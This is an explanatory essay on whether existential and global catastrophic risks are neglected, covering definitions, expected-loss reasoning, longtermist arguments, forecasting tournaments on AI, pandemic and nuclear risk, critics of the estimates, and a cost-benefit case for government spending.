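# Is existential risk neglected? How attention to catastrophic risks is measured and compared with the stakes

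## What does it mean to say that existential risk is neglected?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or severe harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Lists of possible causes include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Since the early 2000s, some philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued that the world neglects such risks, meaning that governments, universities and donors give them far less money and thought than the possible harm warrants. This argument is hard to test, partly because "neglect" covers several claims and partly because nobody can directly measure how seriously a society takes a danger.

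### Existential and global catastrophic risks

The usual definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers any threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic damage to that life's potential for desirable development. Besides extinction, this includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers and a technologically mature future that is irremediably flawed. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a simpler division into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form.

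An asteroid ten kilometres across is a fairly clear example of an existential risk. An impact of that size is the leading explanation for the mass extinction 66 million years ago. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that a similar impact today would threaten human extinction, although some scholars think scattered populations would survive. Nuclear war is the standard example of a global catastrophic risk. Smoke from burning cities could dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One team of modellers estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, while another expects less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Whether it also counts as an existential risk depends on what the survivors could rebuild and whether a weakened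 world could cope with the next threat.

Definitions of catastrophic and existential risk vary from author to author. *Global Catastrophic Risks* draws the line at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a common definition that requires the death of a significant fraction of humanity, or a significant loss of well-being worldwide. Ten million deaths is about one eighth of one per cent of the world's population, so a pandemic of that size could meet the first definition but not the second. American law defines existential risk more narrowly than philosophers do. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which forms part of GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the term refers only to human extinction, with no mention of collapse or dystopia.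 Any total of spending or research on these risks therefore depends on the definition used.

### Expected loss

A risk can be serious because it is likely or because the harm would be great. Expected loss combines the two by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do.

Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, puts the frequency of ten-kilometre asteroid impacts at one every 50 to 100 million years. If an impact would kill all eight billion people now alive, the lower frequency implies 80 expected deaths a year (8 billion divided by 100 million), although the actual number is zero in almost every year. Asteroids one or two kilometres wide strike far more often, about once every 100,000 to one million years, and Parson's total for asteroids of all sizes is 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

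The estimated harm depends heavily on whose lives are counted. The figure of 80 deaths a year from the asteroid covers only people alive today. Including people who would otherwise have been born raises it to 100 million, using Bostrom's most conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations is a key moral priority now, gives great weight to the larger number.

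The probability can also change as evidence accumulates, because Bostrom uses the word to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on current evidence. Parson's frequencies imply a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 that an asteroid of one or two kilometres will strike in any given century. Astronomers have since tracked about 95 per cent of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The asteroids' paths did not change, but these observations lowered the risk, as it could reasonably be judged, by a factor of at least ten. A budget that was too small for the asteroid problem in 1990 might therefore be adequate today.

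### Three claims in one word

When writers call existential risk neglected, they may mean that few resources now go to it, whatever the right amount would be. This is neglectedness in the strict sense, and in principle it can be measured by counting those resources. They may instead mean that there is underinvestment, with spending below the level that some stated standard, such as cost-benefit analysis, would justify. Or they may mean that extra work would do unusual good. This is a claim about marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or work rather than the average unit.

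A risk can be neglected even if the world is not underinvesting in it, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a rare kind of volcanic gas release has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. The world spends $1 million a year on the problem. The only known defence is a network of sealed shelters that would cost $100 billion a year and halve the death toll, averting 500 expected deaths annually. Government agencies price such benefits using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. At $10 million per life, the shelters would yield $5 billion in benefits a year, far less than their cost. The gas release is neglected because almost nobody works on it, but by this standard the world is not underinvesting when it leaves the shelters unbuilt.

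Now suppose that engineers design a ring of warning sensors that would save as many lives for $2 billion a year. The benefits exceed the costs, so spending of $1 million a year is far too low. But the sensors work only as a complete ring, so a donor who adds another $1 million buys a fragment that detects nothing, and the marginal value of that gift is zero. A government that could pay for the whole ring would gain $2.50 for each dollar, but if a vaccination programme returns $20 for each dollar, extra money would do more good there.

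Low spending on a risk does not prove underinvestment, and even where there is underinvestment, the next dollar may not do unusual good. Conversely, a problem on which governments already spend heavily may still deserve more if the stakes are high enough, and a crowded field may contain an excellent project that nobody has funded. Low spending does make it more likely that cheap opportunities remain, which is why some philanthropists consider neglectedness alongside importance and tractability when they compare causes. But spending may also be low because other funders looked and found nothing useful to fund. Even if little is being done, showing that more work would do much good requires separate evidence about the probability and harm of the catastrophe, what the available measures achieve, and what else the money could do.

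### The argument from Posner to Ord

People worried about the end of humanity before anyone complained that the risk was neglected. Ord points out that existential risk was a highly influential idea during the Cold War, when philosophers and mass movements discussed it in terms of nuclear war, and that this discussion faded after the Cold War ended. The general category is more recent. Jehn and colleagues trace the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and credit a 2008 edited volume with making "global catastrophic risk" prominent.

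Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, made an early version of the modern argument in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism receive less attention than their severity warrants, and that cost-benefit analysis supports doing substantially more about them. Parson, reviewing the book, agreed that each of the four deserves more effort but thought that Posner had developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly, so that his conclusions rested on ad hoc arguments about each risk. This is a serious gap, because an argument for underinvestment needs a common standard.

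Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted all future human lives in the value of preventing extinction and estimated the cost-effectiveness of averting an extinction-level asteroid impact. An essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH* offers guesses about why such analysis is lacking: extinction may seem impossible, inevitable, or unimportant beside other social problems, or the methods may seem hopeless.

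In 2013, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he noted how few academic papers dealt with the subject. Ord made the case to a general audience in his 2020 book, where he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six.

The premises of the argument changed over time. Posner's claim was about the results of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, whereas Matheny and Bostrom based much of their case on people not yet born. Someone who rejects longtermism can therefore still accept much of what Posner wanted, and any carelessness in Posner's calculations would not refute Bostrom's argument.

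Bostrom and Ord also had reasons to expect neglect before anyone measured it. Bostrom describes existential safety as a global public good, because whoever pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit, while everyone else, including every later generation, benefits without paying. Markets tend to undersupply such goods, and even a world government that served only its living citizens would have too weak an incentive to provide enough safety. He adds scope insensitivity, the tendency of concern to grow much less than the number of lives at stake. Ord, quoted in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) in the first weeks of the pandemic, said that humanity learns by trial and error and that the will to keep paying for defences weakens once the last disaster is no longer vivid. All three mechanisms are plausible, but they don't show how large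 the underinvestment is, and public goods do sometimes get generous funding.

### Indicators, and what to compare them with

Researchers estimate how seriously people take these risks using indicators, which are countable proxies. The main kinds are money and staff; research output, such as papers; official statements and institutions, such as speeches, strategies, laws and dedicated offices; public opinion; and preparations already made, such as stockpiles, drills and detection systems.

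None of these numbers can show neglect without a benchmark. At a seminar of NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, Ord said that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. The comparison shows that the sum is small, but not that it is too small, because spending on ice cream has no bearing on how much risk a further billion dollars would remove. Expected loss alone is not a sufficient benchmark either, because a risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve little more than some research, however large the loss.

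Cost-benefit analysis comes closer to what the underinvestment claim requires, because it compares the cost of a measure with the harm it would avert. American regulators use it routinely for car safety and air quality. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that it has largely not been applied to the management of catastrophic risk, for reasons that are more procedural than methodological. If he is right, the US government could apply its usual test to these risks but mostly has not. That omission is odd, but it does not show what the result would be.

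Research counts can also miss work on a danger that doesn't use the general label. Jehn and colleagues searched for documents that contain "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and they acknowledge that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. Measures of official attention have the same problem. When the United Nations included an essay by Ord in its Human Development Report, he told the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked, that the UN already engaged a great deal with individual risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less with existential risk as a whole. Searching UN documents only for "existential risk" would miss most of the work on individual risks.

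Surveys may not show how much people's concern about extinction affects their choices. A respondent can say that extinction would be terrible and then vote based on petrol prices. Pollsters therefore distinguish worry from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people have in mind or vote on. Economists ask about willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk. People may not actually pay what they say they would, but their answers at least take a price into account.

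The indicators differ in how much effort and money they take to produce. A minister can mention pandemics in a speech without spending anything. Passing a law takes more effort. The American act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that, but a government could do all this without storing any more vaccine. Stockpiles and drills use money that could be spent on other things, so they are better evidence of priority than any statement, although an expensive programme can also be badly designed.

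Ord sees this gap between words and deeds in ordinary people too. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020), he remarked that many would say the long-term future matters as much as the present, but their actions do not reflect it, or they have not thought through what the view implies. People could also behave this way because they think the danger is remote or that nothing can be done. Fatalism seems rare, however. In one study in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 92.4 per cent of participants said that humanity could act to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In another, 66.9 per cent agreed to some degree that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century.

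## How large are the stakes, and how well are they known?

The expected loss from extinction is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The size of the harm depends largely on a moral question, whether people who might live in the future count, and the answer can change it by a factor of about a million. Forecasters have very little data for estimating the probability, and serious estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

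### The harm

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

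With a population of eight billion, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion people, and the total war kills 80 million more. If only those deaths matter, the majority view is right, and the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit rejected that view because the total war also ends human history. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild, and their descendants might inhabit the Earth for another billion years. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham quotes an estimate that the total war would be something like a million times worse. But if the survivors never recovered, the 99 per cent war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the total war would be worse by a much smaller margin.

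Bostrom turned this line of thought into a calculation. His most conservative figure for the number of future lives assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the total is 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup>, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives. He then considers reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>8</sup>, so this reduction is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

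Bostrom's less conservative figures allow for space settlement and minds that run on computers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) quotes a version that gives a 1 per cent chance to a future with 10<sup>54</sup> people. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs imply a multiple at least a billion times larger. An error that large would ruin the result in most fields, but here the future outweighs every present concern with either figure.

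Monetary estimates can be much lower. Rendall notes that Posner put the cost of extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion. That is a little under $100,000 for each person alive in 2004. American agencies now value a life at around $10 million, about 100 times as much.

### Whether future lives count

Many people doubt that someone who never exists can lose anything, and if humanity died out next year, none of the 10<sup>16</sup> people in Bostrom's sum would ever exist. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Bostrom's sum fits most naturally with total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Cremer and Kemp point to a survey in which only 23.6 per cent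 of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

Defenders of the sum usually reply with what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few generations they change who is born. Suppose a policy ruins the climate of the 23rd century. The people living then would not have existed without it, and if their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off. Yet most of us think the policy would be wrong. This suggests that morality cannot be only about harm to particular people. But in this example somebody will exist whatever we do, so it does not show that creating an extra happy person is as good as saving a living one, which Bostrom's sum requires.

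Some of Ord's arguments do not depend on adding up future lives. A review of *The Precipice* on the blog Slate Star Codex highlights his suggestion that we should keep the Earth safe for later generations because earlier ones kept it safe for us. Cremer and Kemp accept that such arguments give many moral theories a reason to worry about extinction, but deny that the arguments show the far future should dominate our decisions. This seems right, because a debt to our ancestors does not grow in proportion to the number of our possible descendants.

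Discounting also lowers the value placed on the future. Economists routinely give less weight to later costs and benefits, partly because money can earn interest and later generations will probably be richer. Neither reason applies directly to lives. Pure time preference, a further kind of discounting, gives less weight to a harm simply because it happens later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's future population, with ten million births a year for a billion years, is worth only one billion present lives (10 million divided by 0.01), fewer than the eight billion people alive today. The same rate implies that one death now is worse than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years' time. Ord argues against time discounting in an appendix to his book, and few philosophers defend pure time preference for lives, despite its obvious practical appeal.

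A better reason to discount the future is that humanity may not survive to reach it. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that writers such as Bostrom have overstated the value of reducing risk. The first mistake he alleges is in how they handle risk over time. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives requires humanity to last ten million centuries. Even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long requires an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Ord's risk estimate for the coming century is roughly 90,000 times higher, although it also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction.

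A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in each century is *r*, and each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the whole future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is one in six, that is 5*v*, or five more centuries on average. Surviving the present century is worth *v* for that century plus an expected 5*v* afterwards, or 6*v* in total. Bostrom's cut of one in a hundred million is therefore worth 6*v* × 10<sup>-8</sup>. With a billion lives in each century, this comes to 60 lives instead of 100 million. Removing this century's risk altogether would gain only 6*v* × 1/6 = *v*, the value of one century.

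In this model, pessimism about the long run weakens the case for spending a great deal on safety now. The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous. Ord hopes that humanity can reach what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk stays low. If it does, surviving this century makes a very long future possible, and Bostrom's number applies again. The reply is coherent, but it adds a large empirical premise, since the risk would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands and stay there for longer than any institution has lasted. Someone who gives this premise a probability of only 1 per cent still gets a big number, because 1 per cent of 100 million lives is a million, but the case then depends on multiplying one small probability by another.

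Some critics object to this kind of reasoning. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is tiny but not zero, so someone maximizing expected value would hand over the wallet. Philosophers call the willingness to let tiny chances of vast value decide everything "fanaticism". According to Cremer and Kemp, scholars in the field usually answer that the chance of disaster from a hazard such as advanced AI is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp reply that this avoids the problem, because it gives no guidance about risks that really are improbable or speculative. They would give little attention to risks below a threshold of plausibility.

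Thresholds also have problems. A government that ignores every one-in-a-million danger could ignore a thousand of them, which together add up to a danger of about one in a thousand. Cremer and Kemp concede there are good reasons to defend fanaticism. The objection to fanaticism is strongest against calculations like Bostrom's, in which reducing the risk by one in a hundred million matters only because of the enormous number of possible future lives. It has little force against someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying this century, since people buy insurance and wear seat belts against smaller risks.

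### Estimates of the probability

The risk from natural hazards is the easiest to estimate, because humans and their close relatives have lived with them for so long. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a calculation from the survival record of the genus *Homo* that puts the risk of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 9,000 a century. He also cites Baum's caution that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not. But in all the well-known estimates, nearly all of the total risk comes from technology, for which there is no comparable record.

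The best-known estimate is Ord's, which puts the total risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. He judged each hazard separately, giving about 1 in 10 to AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war. The first two make up four fifths of the total. Ord says he aims for the right order of magnitude, not precision. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report his total as the chance of extinction alone.

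Other specialists have given similar or higher figures. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, and the overall estimate was a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100. Cremer and Kemp also list Bostrom's early estimate of more than one in four for existential catastrophe, and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of one in two for collapse or extinction by 2100. The agreement between Ord and the Oxford survey is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom worked at the same institute, and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are likely to think the risk is high.

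Surveys of AI researchers draw on a wider group. In a study published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published AI research. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. The worry is therefore common among people who build the technology. But knowing how to train a model gives them no special knowledge of how societies resist or recover from disasters, which also affects how likely such an outcome is.

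### The forecasting tournament

The most careful attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Of the experts, 32 studied AI, 12 biological risks, 12 nuclear war, 9 climate and 15 long-run risks in general.

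Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, compared their reasons with those of the other group and revised their estimates. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast well. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so on distant questions the organisers also asked participants to predict what others would say. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreed estimates, but in most categories the two groups still disagreed.

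In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist who led the study reports that experts estimated a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters estimated 1 per cent. The gap varied considerably between hazards. The table compares the tournament's median estimates with Ord's, which cover existential catastrophe and a slightly longer period.

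| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The groups disagree about how the hazards rank as well as how large they are. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, while Ord considers an engineered pandemic 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The medians also don't show how widely members of each group disagreed, especially the superforecasters, whose answers about AI ranged over many orders of magnitude.

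The two sides were closer on global catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity (800 million people or more) within five years. The experts gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 9 per cent. Their estimates differed roughly twofold, compared with sixfold for extinction, so much of the dispute is about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

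The failure to agree is harder to explain than the initial gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and may have feared embarrassment less on questions that would not be settled for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

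Selection probably played a part too. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who find the arguments for high risk convincing are more likely to spend their careers on them, so an expert sample will lean towards concern. The superforecasters have a bias too. They earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit could mislead them over 80 years.

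*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 22 people selected because they disagreed discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20 per cent, more than 150 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might bring them closer together, but learning the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups disagreed much less about the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent.

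### More recent evidence

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual results, and experts had assigned 24.6 per cent.

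The rest of the scores do not support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen and on carbon capture. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The AI results are a reason to distrust any low estimate of risk that assumed slow progress, but they do not show how dangerous fast progress is.

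*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for catastrophes from all causes, including AI, was 15 per cent. The two AI estimates are close to those from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2 per cent and experts at about 12 per cent. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have been about the speed of AI development.

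The same survey covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70 per cent chance, slightly higher than the experts' 62 per cent, so they do not give low answers to every question about AI.

### Why nobody can score these forecasts

Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a record of outcomes, because there is only one world, humanity has not gone extinct before, and nobody would be left to check if it did. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they make thousands of predictions and find out the next day whether it rained. If it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance, those forecasts are well calibrated. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary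 forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow and there are no good proxies for long-run outcomes.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show which forecast of extinction was better. A forecaster who gave extinction a 1 per cent chance gave survival a 99 per cent chance, and one who gave extinction 6 per cent gave survival 94 per cent. Survival is only 1.05 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second, so it would be very slight evidence for the lower estimate. Near misses and smaller disasters may provide more evidence, but people already disagree about how a pandemic that kills 20 million bears on the chance of one that kills everybody.

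With so little feedback, people's estimates can depend greatly on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people the odds of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

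Both formats may distort the answer. A percentage scale nudges people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of freak accidents towards tiny fractions. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who work with probabilities more often and had mostly thought about the subject before. But an effect a thousand times smaller could still matter, since answers would differ by a factor of 750 instead of 750,000. Until researchers run the same comparison on experts, nobody can say how much of a 3 per cent estimate comes from the percentage scale.

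The choice of respondents can change the result just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, was 70 per cent. They had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for alarm, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public or researchers think.

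### Critics of the estimates

Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique while working at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge. They call the study of global catastrophe vital but criticise its methods. The standard definitions refer to the destruction of humanity's "potential", but do not specify how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Researchers can therefore disagree about the probability of an existential catastrophe because they have different events in mind. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures would be good.

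Cremer and Kemp also object to estimating risk one hazard at a time. Specialists in climate and disaster risk consider the hazard itself, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how responses may cause further harm. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could do enormous damage if it hit a critical part of the world's infrastructure. On this view, researchers should ask how much climate change or nuclear war adds to the overall danger, not whether either could "kill everyone" by itself. Cremer and Kemp think the usual approach favours speculative hazards such as AI, because nobody can yet rule out stories about how they might kill everyone.

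These are good reasons to put less trust in the numbers, but they do not show that the numbers are too high. Models that leave out the interactions between hazards may well understate the risk. A government also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to estimate anything, because it will still prioritise some dangers over others in its budget. Cremer and Kemp are more persuasive when they warn that a figure such as one in six makes the judgement behind it look more scientific to the public than it is.

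In October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that warnings about existential risk from AI are sincere but mistaken, and can get in the way of work on AI safety. They think AI is comparable in scale to the industrial revolution and amplifies dangers that societies already face. Yet they agree that the world spends far too little on protection against catastrophes. Their main examples are pandemics, where governments did not implement most expert recommendations, and cyberattacks. They say the cybersecurity profession has no tradition of modelling systemic disasters, although a chain of failures could shut down much of the internet for a long time.

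Narayanan and Kapoor's position shows that someone can reject the case about AI and still find underinvestment in catastrophic risk. Nobody has a track record for predicting the collapse of the internet either, so they cannot be rejecting AI existential risk only because it has never happened. They distinguish between dangers with well-understood causes and those that require a chain of speculative steps. The distinction is reasonable but one of degree, and an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would fall somewhere in between.

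### Measuring neglect with an uncertain denominator

A common way to compare neglected problems is to divide the money spent on each by its expected loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing extinction from AI, and that only people alive today count. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 implies about 390,000 expected deaths a year, so spending is about $2,600 per expected death. The experts' estimate of 3 per cent implies about 3.1 million, so spending is about $320 per expected death. The problem therefore looks about eight times more neglected if the experts are right. Counting future generations can increase the difference much further, because it changes the estimated harm as well.

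Small gaps in spending therefore don't show that one danger is more neglected than another. Even if a society spends three times as much per expected death on one danger as on another, using different forecasters' estimates could easily reverse the comparison. For example, if nuclear war and engineered pandemics had equal budgets, the superforecasters' extinction estimates would make nuclear war look more neglected, but Ord's would make pandemics look far more neglected.

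The gap between the stakes and the attention they receive can be very large even if the lower risk estimates are right. The superforecasters' 1 per cent for extinction from all causes implies about a million expected deaths a year among people now alive, which is close to the number who die in road accidents. This comparison leaves out future generations and the more alarming estimates, but it would fail if the percentage scale had inflated the superforecasters' answers as much as it seems to have inflated the public's. An analyst can also start with the cost of a particular measure and calculate the probability of catastrophe below which it would not be worth funding. If that break-even probability is well below the sceptics' estimate, both sides can support the measure even though they disagree about the risk.

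## How much spending would the stakes justify?

To turn an estimate of risk into a budget, a government needs to put a monetary value on the deaths it would avert. American agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would be saved, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what they would pay to escape certain death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021 and uses $14.2 million for 2025.

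Economists get these numbers from surveys or from people's behavior, such as what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for a volume of essays on longtermism.

This price is probably too low for a catastrophe, because it treats five billion deaths as separate accidents and adds nothing for the loss of the hospitals, farms and governments that survivors would need. But people can't pay proportionally more to avoid larger risks. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 10 per cent chance of death is worth $1 million, which most people don't have.

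### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the American government should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The nuclear figure is disputable because it assumes that any full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people.

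Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at $319.6 billion over ten years and use $400 billion as an upper limit.

They then assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. The package would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion.

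They also discount the benefit because it comes after the spending. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start, the benefit arrives ten years later, and the discount rate is 7 per cent a year, the highest that American regulators use. Dividing the $1.27 trillion benefit by 1.07<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.97, gives a present value of $646 billion, so the package returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. Americans who are already alive receive about 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

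Most of these choices weaken the case for the paper's conclusion. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a cut of 0.5 points, which the authors consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

### The assumed cut in risk

The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we now know, and claim that in at least one in 1,000 of them the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade. This only restates the assumption in a form that is easier to picture. They call one in 1,000 a low bar and say a full defence would need more space than a chapter allows.

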